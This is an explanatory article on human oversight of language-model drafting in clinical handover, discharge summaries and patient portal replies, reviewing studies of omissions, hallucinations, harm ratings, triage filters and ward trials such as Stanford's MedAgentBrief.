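# Human oversight of automated clinical handover and patient messaging

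## Clinical handover, patient messages and what is being automated

Clinical handover (handoff in the United States) is the transfer of responsibility for a patient's care, and the accompanying information, to another clinician or team. Hospitals do it at every change of shift. Discharge summaries give the same kind of information to the doctors who take over after a hospital stay, and written messages convey it to patients. Until recently clinicians wrote all of these texts. Hospitals and clinics now also draft them with large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Some systems talk to patients without a clinician approving each reply. Human oversight means the arrangements by which clinicians catch errors in such text before or after it reaches the reader. Here, "clinician" means any licensed health professional, and "physician"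 means a medical doctor.

### Handover and why it is risky

Most handovers are short and routine. *Handoffs and Handovers*, an entry in PSNet, the patient-safety library of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a physician who has been on call overnight telling the incoming physician about the patients she admitted and what to watch for. Nurses do the same at the end of a shift. A handover transfers responsibility as well as information. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues, 2025) quotes the British Medical Association's definition, which refers to transferring "professional responsibility and accountability for some or all aspects of care", temporarily or permanently. According to AHRQ's *Tool: Handoff*, investigations of serious incidents have found that confusion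 over who is responsible for a patient, or exactly when that responsibility begins, is a major contributor to medical error.

At handover, someone who knows the patient leaves, along with any information they did not pass on. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the start of the night shift is especially dangerous because the physician on duty covers more patients, does not know most of them, and has less supervision from senior doctors. Speech at handover is also imprecise. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) had two experienced nurses label 203 artificial handover transcripts. They gave the nurses examples of wording that ought to prompt a question, such as "I think ENT reviewed him" (ENT is the ear, nose and throat team) and "Bloods to be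 checked later", which does not specify who will check them. The nurses agreed only slightly more than chance on which phrases were uncertain, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

It is hard to say how much harm handovers cause. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a continuing review of patient-safety research, cites figures from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals: communication failures played at least some part in 30% of malpractice claims and in more than 1,700 deaths over five years. Those figures cover all communication failures, not just handovers. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs* repeats a much larger claim from an earlier source, that ineffective handovers are responsible for 80% of serious medical errors. That claim deserves caution because a failed handover is usually one of several failures that lead to a bad outcome,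 as the AHRQ review notes from earlier research, so its share of the harm is difficult to isolate.

Hospitals have tried to reduce the risk by fixing what people say and in what order. The most studied format is I-PASS, which the paediatrician Amy Starmer and her team developed in 2011. AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* sets out what goes under each of its five headings:

- Illness severity: stable, unstable, or a "watcher", meaning a patient who may get worse.
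- Patient summary: what brought the patient in, the course of treatment so far, the current assessment and the plan.
- Action list: what remains to be done, by when, and who will do it.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might happen on the next shift, and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the person taking over summarises what he or she has heard, asks questions and restates the tasks.

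Starmer's group tried the format in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada from 2011 to 2013 (*Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*, The Hospitalist, 2014). Their study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events (harm to patients that better care would have avoided) fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

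The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without randomisation, so other improvements over those years could account for part of the result. A shift towards healthier patients is a less likely explanation, because it would probably also have reduced non-preventable adverse events, which hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions). Only six of the nine sites showed a significant fall in errors. AONL's *Hand-off tool reduces adverse events, study finds* (2022) summarises a later study in 32 hospitals, which found a 47% fall in reported adverse events related to handover, though that figure depends on what staff choose to report. AHRQ's review rates the evidence for I-PASS as moderate certainty, with most of it coming from teaching hospitals. It finds only low-certainty evidence for SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a format for clinical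 communication used particularly by nurses.

Along with the five I-PASS headings, the hospitals introduced staff training, observation of handovers by senior doctors, and a campaign to keep the habit going. The results therefore don't show how much the headings contributed alone. This matters for automation because a language model that fills in an I-PASS template supplies only that part of the programme. It can draft the first four headings from the chart, but the fifth is a conversation in which the incoming clinician can notice that something doesn't make sense and ask about it.

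Software supported handover well before language models, mostly in simple ways. Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues found 53 studies of handover technology published from 2010 to the start of 2024. The most common tools were checklists inside the electronic record and electronic versions of formats such as I-PASS. Five studies described tools that drew their content automatically from the record. None reported successfully introducing artificial intelligence for handover in clinical practice, so all the evidence on language models in this role is more recent.

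### Portal messages

A portal message is a written message between a patient and a care team, sent through the online record system. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 366 studies, found that patients use the portal to request repeat prescriptions, arrange appointments, discuss test results and ask clinical questions. Primary care physicians and nurse practitioners answer most messages, though practices also delegate messages to other staff. *Characterizing Patient Portal Usage and Implications* (Rahat, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a rural population, relatives and other care partners wrote roughly 55–60% of the messages for patients with dementia, compared with 5% for patients without it.

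Jane Long and colleagues at New York University analysed 140 million patient records from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. They found that patients wrote an average of 0.99 messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153% (HealthDay, 2026). The total number of messages must have grown even faster, because the number of people with an active Epic record also rose, from 94 million to 140 million, according to NYU Langone Health. The messages have added to existing work, since telephone calls fell by only 6% and office visits rose by 17%, according to Healthcare Dive.

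Much of this work brings in no money. Guo and colleagues describe billing codes from the US agency that runs Medicare, which apply only when a message involves medical decision-making and takes more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. A draft that saves a minute on each reply therefore appeals to clinics, which explains much of the interest in automation.

Response time also affects safety. Guo and colleagues report that patients are often unsure which messages count as "non-urgent", the kind portals are meant for. In the rural study by Rahat and colleagues, the median response time was 10.6 hours. Whether or not a language model is involved, a patient who describes the start of a heart attack in a portal message may wait overnight for someone to read it.

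### From the chart to the reader

Suppose a patient writes, "My ankles have been swelling since I started the new blood pressure tablet. Is that normal?" An automated system first gathers the medication list, recent notes and relevant diagnoses from the patient's record. Guo and colleagues found that drafts tended to improve when the model received the clinician's most recent assessment and plan. A gap at this stage is hard to repair later, because a draft can agree with everything the system collected and still be wrong about the patient. For example, a reassuring reply will look sound if the collected notes leave out a history of heart failure.

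Next the model drafts a reply, which might explain that some blood pressure tablets commonly cause swollen ankles. An automatic software check can then look for errors by comparing the draft with the record, for example to confirm that the patient takes the drug mentioned. A clinician then reads the draft, edits it if necessary, and decides whether it is right for this patient, who may need an examination more than an explanation. Finally, the system sends the reply.

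Escalation means passing a case from the automated system to a clinician, with a time limit for action. A safe system must be able to escalate at any point, although process diagrams usually show escalation near the end. If the patient had added that she was short of breath, the message should have gone to a nurse before any drafting began. In the last stage, monitoring, staff track complaints, corrections and missed emergencies over weeks and months to look for faults that no single message would reveal.

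Handover notes go through the same stages, but the incoming physician who reads them has the chart to hand and the training to doubt what they say. A patient at home has neither, and so may act on an error that a physician would question.

### Four degrees of automation

Clinics can leave more or less of this route to software, and one clinic may use several arrangements side by side.

The most cautious arrangement is a draft that a clinician reviews before sending. Epic's drafting tool works this way in most places. It drafts a reply to the question about swollen ankles, and a nurse corrects a line and sends it. Most healthcare organisations require such a review, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*.

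A clinic can also let software send administrative messages by itself while clinicians handle everything else. For example, when a patient asks to move Tuesday's appointment, the system offers Thursday and confirms it. But it can be hard to decide which messages are administrative. TechTarget counts prescription refills as administrative, yet a request for more heart tablets that ends with "I nearly fainted twice this week" is a clinical message. Safety therefore depends on how well the software sorts messages and what it does with those that mix administrative and clinical content.

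In an automatic conversation with escalation, no clinician sees the system's words before they reach the patient. A hospital's system might phone a man two days after a hernia operation, ask about pain, fever and the wound, and answer simple questions about showering. If he reports a fever, it passes him to a nurse. Clinicians see only the cases that the system escalates.

When messages are sent automatically and reviewed afterwards, no clinician checks them before they go out. For example, the system may send a patient an explanation within minutes of a normal laboratory result, and a physician reads a sample of these letters the following week. This kind of review is good at finding common faults but likely to miss rare ones. If one letter in a batch of 2,000 is dangerous and the physician reads 100 at random, there is a 5% chance that the sample includes it, and the patient will already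 have had the letter for a week.

The safety of a message depends on its content and likely reader as well as the degree of automation. An automatic appointment reminder carries less risk than a hurriedly reviewed draft about chest pain, even though the reminder is more automated.

### Errors, tests and harm

An omission is clinically relevant information that is missing from the text. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the source record supports. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes both from inaccuracies, where the draft contradicts a correct value in the record. The summaries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but the examples still show the differences well. One summary left out the concern that a patient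 had overdosed on paracetamol (an omission). Another included rheumatology and neurology appointments that appeared nowhere in the notes (a hallucination). A third reported a bedside eye-movement test as positive when it was negative (an inaccuracy).

Other researchers define these errors differently. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* classes as a hallucination a summary's claim that the narrowing of a patient's heart valve was "severe" when it was "moderate". Under Williams and colleagues' rule, it would be an inaccuracy. Counts from two studies are comparable only if their definitions match. In the same evaluation, ten physicians using a live tool complained of missing information more often than of hallucinations. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a reader can look up a doubtful statement but has no hint of where to look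 for a missing one.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough, makes this worse. A nurse who has found no problems in 30 drafts in a row has good reason to read the next one faster. Experiments on clinician review can measure how strong the effect is in practice.

A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. If 20 of 10,000 portal messages are urgent, a filter with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 19 of them and miss one. The miss is an example of under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is. The filter would also flag 5% of the other 9,980 messages, producing 499 false alarms, so staff would open about 27 flagged messages for every urgent one. When emergencies are rare, most of the messages flagged by even a good filter are false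 alarms, and making the filter less sensitive to reduce the staff's workload would cause it to miss more emergencies.

Several studies judge the severity of errors with a harm scale borrowed from AHRQ, which created it so that hospitals could classify safety incidents uniformly. The original categories, listed as *LL2819-2* in the LOINC catalogue of standard medical codes, are death, severe harm, moderate harm, mild harm and no harm. These describe what happened to a patient, but researchers testing drafts usually have no such outcome, so Williams and colleagues adapted the scale to potential harm. Their levels are none (0), distress or inconvenience (1), additional treatment (2), temporary harm (3), permanent harm (4), lifelong injury or disfigurement (5), severe permanent harm (6) and death (7). Each score is a physician's estimate of what an error could do, and a single physician gave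 all the scores in their study.

Averages on the scale can hide serious errors, and they depend on whether single errors or whole texts are scored. The mean for GPT-4's errors was 0.57, but one scored 6 because the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The model invented that statement to fill a gap left by the removal of identifying details, so the test conditions helped to cause the mistake. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, single errors by the model and by physicians had almost the same average potential for harm, at 1.35 and 1.34. When whole summaries were scored, the model's were worse, at 0.84 against 0.36 for the physicians'.

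## Drafting handover notes and discharge summaries

A hospital doctor writing a discharge summary has to reduce days or weeks of notes to about a page. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, estimates that this takes her 15 to 30 minutes per patient, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. A language model that drafts the summary also has to select the relevant notes, condense them, and arrange the result in a set format. Information can be lost or change meaning at each step.

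MedAgentBrief is a drafting system that Stanford built for its own use and has tried on a ward. It writes the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes a rough draft from only the admission note and the last progress note (the regular entry in which staff record how a patient is doing). It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adding whatever seems important and tagging each addition with its source note. Finally, the model checks the draft for statements that the notes don't support, and the software turns the tags into citations.

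The developers compared this process with giving the model all the notes at once. For each of 30 patients, senior physicians chose three key facts from the original discharge summary, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. An automated checker then counted how many of these facts appeared in each draft. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the share rose from 48% with all the notes at once to 65% with one note at a time. Going note by note helped every model they tried, though it cost more and took longer. Even so, GPT-4o's drafts lacked about a third of the facts that physicians thought a good summary had to include. The test also favours physicians, because the facts come from their summaries and it cannot detect anything they left out.

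### Selecting the notes

When Stanford put MedAgentBrief on a ward in 2025, the system read every signed physician note from the patient's stay. Its drafts would omit information found only in other parts of the record, such as a nurse's note that the patient couldn't manage the stairs or a laboratory result that no doctor mentioned. The system produced its drafts at midnight, so they also couldn't include anything from the day the patient went home, when a doctor might still change a prescription or receive a late test result.

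Epic's drafting tool has similar gaps. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested it at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The tool received the patient's problem list, some coded events and certain types of notes. It had access to vital signs, laboratory results, scans and details of operations only where someone had written about them in a note.

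Older tools could process much less text. In 2024, physicians at the University of California, San Diego tried an Epic chart summariser that used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), including its own output. One physician quoted in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* complained that the limit had restricted the summary to two notes. The notes from a whole hospital stay will usually fit within a newer model's limit, but longer inputs cost more and can cause errors, so developers still have a reason to select which notes to include.

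In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o why each patient had come to the emergency department and asked it to choose from up to seven types of document from the patient's last hospital stay. On average, it chose about half of those available. It always chose the heart tracing and usually the heart ultrasound for patients who were short of breath, but chose neither for the four patients with back pain.

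This is sensible for most patients, and a busy doctor might well do the same. Occasionally, though, back pain is the first sign of a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart, and an old ultrasound showing a widened aorta could then be the most important document in the record. A selection rule that works for typical patients may fail for an unusual one, and a doctor could not tell from the draft that anything was missing.

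### Condensing and formatting

Models that condense patient records often get the timing or order of events wrong. In early tests, Golchini and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes presented a long-standing condition as a new complaint, or attributed an old test result to the current visit. The first mistake could lead to unnecessary tests, and the second could falsely reassure a doctor if last year's normal result appeared to be today's. Showing the model three similar summaries written by physicians greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

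A draft can also be factually correct but omit how the facts are connected. Grolleau and colleagues describe a patient who had switched from fondaparinux to apixaban, both drugs against blood clots. A draft described this only as starting apixaban. The patient was taking apixaban, but the next doctor would not know about the earlier drug or think to ask why the treatment had changed. If the patient had developed a clot while taking fondaparinux, that history would affect later treatment decisions.

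A draft can also easily leave out doctors' doubts about a diagnosis. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the paper on MedAgentBrief's ward trial, which describes three kinds of omission that physicians reported. Some drafts left out plans for stable long-term conditions, some gave too little emphasis to details they mentioned, and some did not convey that the diagnosis was uncertain or that doctors were considering more than one. Suppose the notes say that a patient probably has pneumonia but could have a clot in the lung. Shortening this to "treated for pneumonia" makes the summary easier to read, but it removes the next doctor's reason to reconsider the diagnosis if the patient becomes breathless at home.

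The format of a draft affects which information it includes. MedAgentBrief's drafts consist of one introductory sentence, a short account of the stay, and a section for each diagnosis. Stanford's physicians based this layout on a template for good discharge summaries. *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* opens with a man who has a chronic viral infection, which he treats only some of the time, and has come to hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding and withdrawal symptoms. This layout helps a family doctor find each problem quickly, but it has no obvious place for information that doesn't belong to a diagnosis, such as the fact that a patient's wife can no longer look after him.

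In Groningen, the model's discharge summaries were shorter on average than physicians' and varied much less in length. Physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966, while the model's averaged 124 and the longest was 176. Summaries this short may be enough after a routine hip operation, but they leave little room for a patient who has had several complications over six weeks. Of the 292 model summaries, 20 scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Half of these lacked part of the clinical course, and nearly half lacked part of the management plan. The tool used the same instructions for all 16 departments, and Mehri and colleagues suggest that tailoring them to each department might work better.

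### Stanford's ward trial

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in California, and published the results in May 2026. The system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each morning the unit's 11 hospitalists (physicians who specialise in treating inpatients) received an email with a new draft for each of their patients and a feedback form. They could use, edit or ignore the drafts. Physicians used an edited draft in the final summary for 219 (57%) of the 384 patients who went home during the trial, according to the conference abstract *MedAgentBrief*.

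The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They also estimated what harm each draft could do if nobody edited it. The conference abstract lists 88 drafts with no potential for harm, 11 with potential for mild harm and one likely to cause moderate harm. Of the 11, physicians thought that mild harm was unlikely in nine cases, likely in one and extremely likely in one. Stanford's news article gives the same figures except that it lists 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, which brings the total to 110.

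These rates may be too favourable. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but on only 12 of the 165 they didn't use. If some drafts went unused because they were poor, errors were more common across all the drafts than in the 100 with feedback. The unit's patients were also less seriously ill than most, and nobody rated the physicians' own summaries for comparison. No physician saw potential for severe harm, but 100 drafts are too few to learn much from about rare errors.

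The case of moderate harm shows how much these ratings depend on judgement. The draft recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally assume that the oral antibiotics were the rest of the treatment. A family doctor might then stop them once the infection seemed to have cleared, leaving the patient unprotected. The physician who rated the draft thought that moderate harm was likely, but two independent investigators reviewed the case and decided that it posed no risk.

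Both views are understandable. The wording did not tell anyone to do anything dangerous, and a careful reader might have asked about it. But the omission changed the meaning of a true statement, and whether that leads to harm depends on what the next doctor already knows and then does. Because this was the only such case, the trial's rate of moderate harm is 1% or zero, depending on whose judgement one accepts.

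The drafts saved less time than the more than ten minutes per summary that physicians believed they were saving. The electronic record's logs covered seven physicians before and during the trial, and the largest reduction in any physician's median time was 2.9 minutes. Two of the seven took longer. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers attribute to revising a draft being less tiring than starting from nothing. The burnout result comes from ten physicians with no control group, and two of the ten reported more burnout than before. The researchers warned that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

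MedAgentBrief stayed in use for six months after the trial. In April 2026 Stanford switched it off in favour of a similar tool from its electronic records supplier. Another tool may use a different model, notes and format, so it needs its own evaluation. Grolleau's team plans to develop a way to test vendors' tools.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

In the Stanford trial, drafts with omissions outnumbered drafts with hallucinations by more than ten to one. In comments on 147 summaries, the San Diego physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information five times. One summary left out a patient's ongoing tests for a kidney transplant, though one of its source notes mentioned them. The San Diego paper also cites Asgari and colleagues (2025), who found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in a study of 450 clinical notes.

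Asgari's percentages look much lower than Stanford's, but these percentages depend heavily on whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries. If 3% of sentences contain an error and errors occur independently, about 26% of ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one.

All these counts probably understate omissions, because reviewers can count only the omissions they notice. Noticing one requires knowing the patient already or reading the whole record, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. The Stanford physicians were treating the patients whose drafts they rated, so they had a fair chance of noticing gaps. The reviewers in Groningen did not have the full record. They could spot an omission by comparing the model's summary with the physician's, but they had no way to notice a fact missing from both. They reported no hallucinations, but without the record they could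 easily have missed a plausible one.

MedAgentBrief's safeguards also don't help catch facts that were left out of the draft. The citations let a doctor trace each statement in the draft to its source, and the final check looks for statements without a source.

A wrong word can be just as hard to notice if it is plausible. For example, one San Diego summary misstated how narrow a patient's heart valve was. According to the physician's original comment, quoted in the paper, the cardiology note said "Severe" and the summary said moderate. The paper's discussion suggests the reverse, that the model exaggerated "moderate" to "severe", but the comment is more likely to be right because the physician compared the two texts.

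The direction matters to the patient because a doctor who reads "severe" will probably check the latest heart scan before acting, while one who reads "moderate" may see no need to. A patient who needs a new valve could then wait months for a referral.

### Handover from the emergency department

A discharge summary mostly records what happened during a stay that is ending. A handover note from the emergency department to a ward describes a patient whose diagnosis may still be open and whose condition may change within the hour. Writing the handover note therefore takes more judgement, and less of the important information is already written down.

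*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) describes an early system that Hartman, Zhang and colleagues built at a New York hospital with a small version of Llama 2, a Meta model that is now several generations old. Fixed rules copied laboratory results, vital signs, medications, requests for specialists and radiologists' conclusions straight from the record. The model wrote only the parts that needed prose: the history, the possible diagnoses, events in the department, the immediate plan and where the patient was going next. This division is sensible because the model can't invent a laboratory result that is copied by rule.

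Three emergency physicians compared the model's notes with physicians' notes for 50 patients. On a safety scale where 1 meant a life-threatening risk and 5 meant no risk, the model's notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' 4.50. None of the model's five hallucinations posed more than a mild risk. Missing information and faulty logic were more serious problems. Reviewers gave the model's notes a 2 for the risk from missing information in 13 of 150 ratings, and a 2 for the risk from faulty logic in 11 of 150. No physician's note received a 2 for either. The model's notes still scored higher than the physicians' on automatic measures that compare a note's wording with a reference text, so those measures clearly missed something that mattered to the reviewers.

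Between February and April 2024, clinicians at NYU Langone in New York tried using GPT-4 to draft handover summaries in the I-PASS format. Emergency clinicians rated the drafts during their shifts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) reports a median score of 4 out of 5 for quality and usefulness across 50 cases, with safety concerns in three (6%). In six comments, clinicians noted missing medications, laboratory results or other essential details. In eight, they disagreed with how the model had described a patient's stability, vital signs or tests.

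The raters in this study were the people handing patients over, who could judge whether a summary was accurate because they knew what it should have contained. The ward doctors who would have relied on the summaries did not take part, and only they could have said whether the summaries gave them enough information to look after the patients.

### What a draft can contain under each I-PASS heading

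The disagreements over stability at NYU Langone concern the first I-PASS heading, illness severity. Software can copy a patient's blood pressure or calculate a score for the risk of deterioration, but a "watcher" may have numbers that still look acceptable. Conway and colleagues give examples of how nurses express this worry, such as "he seems off today". The nurse can make that comparison because she saw the patient yesterday. If she says it aloud and nobody writes it down, the model can't use it and may label the patient stable.

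The patient summary is the easiest part to draft, because the admission note and progress notes already contain most of it. The main risks here are those described above, such as an omitted diagnosis or a muddled timeline. Some of what the doctor knows may also be missing from the notes, for example that the patient agreed to treatment only after a long talk with his daughter.

The record contains only part of the action list. Software can reliably copy an outstanding blood test order, but not an agreement that two doctors made in the corridor. The record also may not show who is supposed to act on the result, and an entry such as "Check haemoglobin at 10 p.m." is useful only if a particular person knows it is their job.

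Contingency plans are harder still. Suppose the man with the gastrointestinal bleed in Stanford's sample is staying on the ward overnight. A model could easily write that if he vomits blood, the night doctor should repeat the blood count and call the endoscopy team. This is reasonable general advice, but it is a new medical recommendation rather than a summary, and Stanford's developers excluded new recommendations from MedAgentBrief's task. It might also be wrong for this man, for example if the endoscopist has already tried once to stop the bleeding and has told the day doctor to call a surgeon next time. If that conversation isn't in the notes, a plausible plan could be more dangerous than an empty heading, which would at least give the night doctor a reason to ask.

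No draft can supply the synthesis by the receiver, but software might support the handover conversation by analysing what is said. Conway and colleagues tested this with their artificial transcripts of nursing handovers, asking three models to identify which checklist items the nurses had covered and to find phrases that expressed uncertainty.

The best model, GPT-5.2, did well on the checklist after the researchers optimised its instructions, with an F1 score of 0.85. F1 combines the share of true items a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct (1 is perfect). The model was much worse at spotting uncertain wording. It found 56% of the phrases that both nurses had marked, and about two-thirds of the phrases it flagged were false alarms. Part of the difficulty lies in the task, since the nurses barely agreed on which phrases were uncertain. The model did better with open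 admissions of ignorance such as "I don't know his allergies", finding 80% of them, but there were few of them in the data.

These results suggest that software could prompt the incoming nurse to ask about allergies but would often miss a colleague's vague worry. If the software fails to register that someone mentioned allergies, the nurse loses a few seconds asking again, but if it wrongly ticks allergies off the checklist, she may never ask. The transcripts were tidier than real speech on a ward, and GPT-5 had written some of them, which may have made them easier for a related model.

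### Human-written notes leave things out too

Defenders of automated drafting can fairly reply that doctors also write incomplete notes. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, a 2026 paper, cites more than fifteen years of research showing that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete or late. Hartman's team found that the hospital's own handover notes varied so much in quality that the researchers and physicians spent 200 hours improving them before using them to train the model.

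Several studies have compared discharge summaries written by language models with those written by physicians. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* covered 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In an analysis from July 2024, 22 physicians judged the summaries without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them. They found an average of 2.91 errors in each of the model's summaries and 1.82 in each of the physicians'. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm or worse. Overall, the reviewers liked the two kinds of summary equally well, and they found the model's more concise.

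Four of the studies asked reviewers to score completeness out of 5:

| Study | Type of text | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Discharge summary | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Mehri and colleagues | Discharge summary | 4.5 (median) | 5.0 (median) |
| Hartman and colleagues | Emergency handover note | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Golchini and colleagues | One-sentence emergency summary | 3.69 | 3.25 |

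The scores come from different reviewers and kinds of text, so they are comparable only within each row. Physicians did better in three of the four rows. In Groningen, reviewers found the two kinds of summary equally correct, but both reviewers said they would rely on the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and on the model's in 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'.

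In the exception, by Golchini and colleagues, reviewers also rated the model as more accurate, at 4.18 against 3.40 for the physicians. But the physicians had written their sentences after meeting the patients, while the reviewers saw only the old notes that the model had used, so anything a physician had learned at the bedside could look like an invention. The researchers say that their results probably overstate the model's advantage. Only one reviewer judged each case. The task may also suit a model better, since it involves finding the important points in old records rather than explaining what doctors are thinking now.

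In another study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays until they met a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the model's text on average and 44.8% of the text that other physicians had written. The model's summaries were at least as complete after editing, but they contained more hallucinations. Editors may change less of a draft because it is better or because they overlooked something.

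Models and physicians sometimes leave out different things. One of Golchini's reviewers noted that one summary left out that a patient wasn't taking the drug prescribed for a known blood clot, while the other didn't name a particular substance. This is a good reason to use both a model and a physician, provided the physician adds her own knowledge. Liang found MedAgentBrief most helpful for complicated patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before they went home. One draft alerted her to a patient's anaemia, which she hadn't been fully aware of and which the family doctor needed to know about. But a physician who has only just met a patient will also find it hard to notice what the draft has left out.

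## Drafting replies to patient messages

Unlike a discharge summary, which condenses an existing record, a reply to a patient often depends on information that nobody has recorded yet, such as whether a rash has blistered or whether a woman with nausea could be pregnant. A good draft may therefore need to ask the patient for that information instead of giving an answer. Tools that draft replies also tend to work from much less of the record than tools that draft summaries.

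### How a draft appears beside the message

Most live trials of drafted replies have taken place in Epic, according to Guo and colleagues. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the university hospital in Groningen offered Epic's tool to clinicians in 14 specialties from March to June 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, first sorted each message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, or written instructions, to which the software added the patient's message and selected chart data, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. GPT-4 then wrote a draft. The clinician saw it beside the message and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. Nobody could send a draft without opening it first.

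The category affects which parts of the chart the model receives. At New York University, the model received recent test results for a message about results and the current medication list for a refill request, according to Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*. If the software miscategorizes a message, the model may draft a reply without the most relevant part of the record.

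*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a draft reply from the University of California, San Diego, to a patient who had written about knee and elbow pain. The draft welcomed the improvement in the knee, mentioned a possible X-ray or physiotherapy for the elbow, put off the decision until the next appointment, and explained where test results would appear. Apart from the appointment date and the absence of results, it could have been sent to almost anyone with a sore elbow. The draft was 103 words long, and the physician's own reply was 59.

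Hospitals can adjust the prompts. The Groningen team revised each one three to six times and tested every version on at least 20 old messages, which let them correct mistakes such as a Dutch draft that turned "hearing loss" into "no ears". Their agreement with Epic prevents them from publishing the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether a fault comes from the model or from its instructions. Afshar, Gao and colleagues published theirs in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (2024). One version includes instructions to be helpful and honest, keep a positive tone and avoid mentioning other physicians. That last instruction could cause trouble when the reply should tell the patient to ring their cardiologist.

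Some messages get no draft. In a Stanford pilot in 2023, the software skipped messages that had an attachment, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* that a quarter of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered had no draft, mostly because of these exclusions. Similar rules elsewhere could leave many messages about patients with dementia without drafts, because relatives and other care partners often write them.

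### What the model does not receive

In a pilot at Ohio State University from September 2023 to April 2024, the model received the patient's preferred name and pharmacy with every message. For general messages, it also received age, allergies and future appointments. For clerical messages, which covered paperwork, letters, medications and test results, it received the medication list, the patient's employer and test results from about the previous four months (2,922 hours). It never received clinic notes or earlier messages. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) attribute these restrictions to privacy concerns, the cost of longer inputs and technical time limits.

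The patient in the earlier example has had swollen ankles since she started a new blood pressure tablet. If the software treated her question as general, the model would not receive her medication list and could not tell which tablet she meant. Stanford's prompts included the last clinic note, which would help if her last visit was about her blood pressure.

Some information is unlikely to reach the model under any of these arrangements. A nurse may have spoken to the patient by phone yesterday without recording the details. A doctor who examined the patient last week may remember how firm a swelling felt. Patients also refer to earlier conversations, as in "Is it still all right to do what we discussed?", and a model without a record of that conversation can only guess at the answer.

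In an exchange from Groningen, a physician improved on a sensible draft by considering why the patient was having a test. The patient had recently had norovirus and needed to know when to send in a stool sample. The draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and suggested waiting until then. The physician noted that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what further tests might follow a high result.

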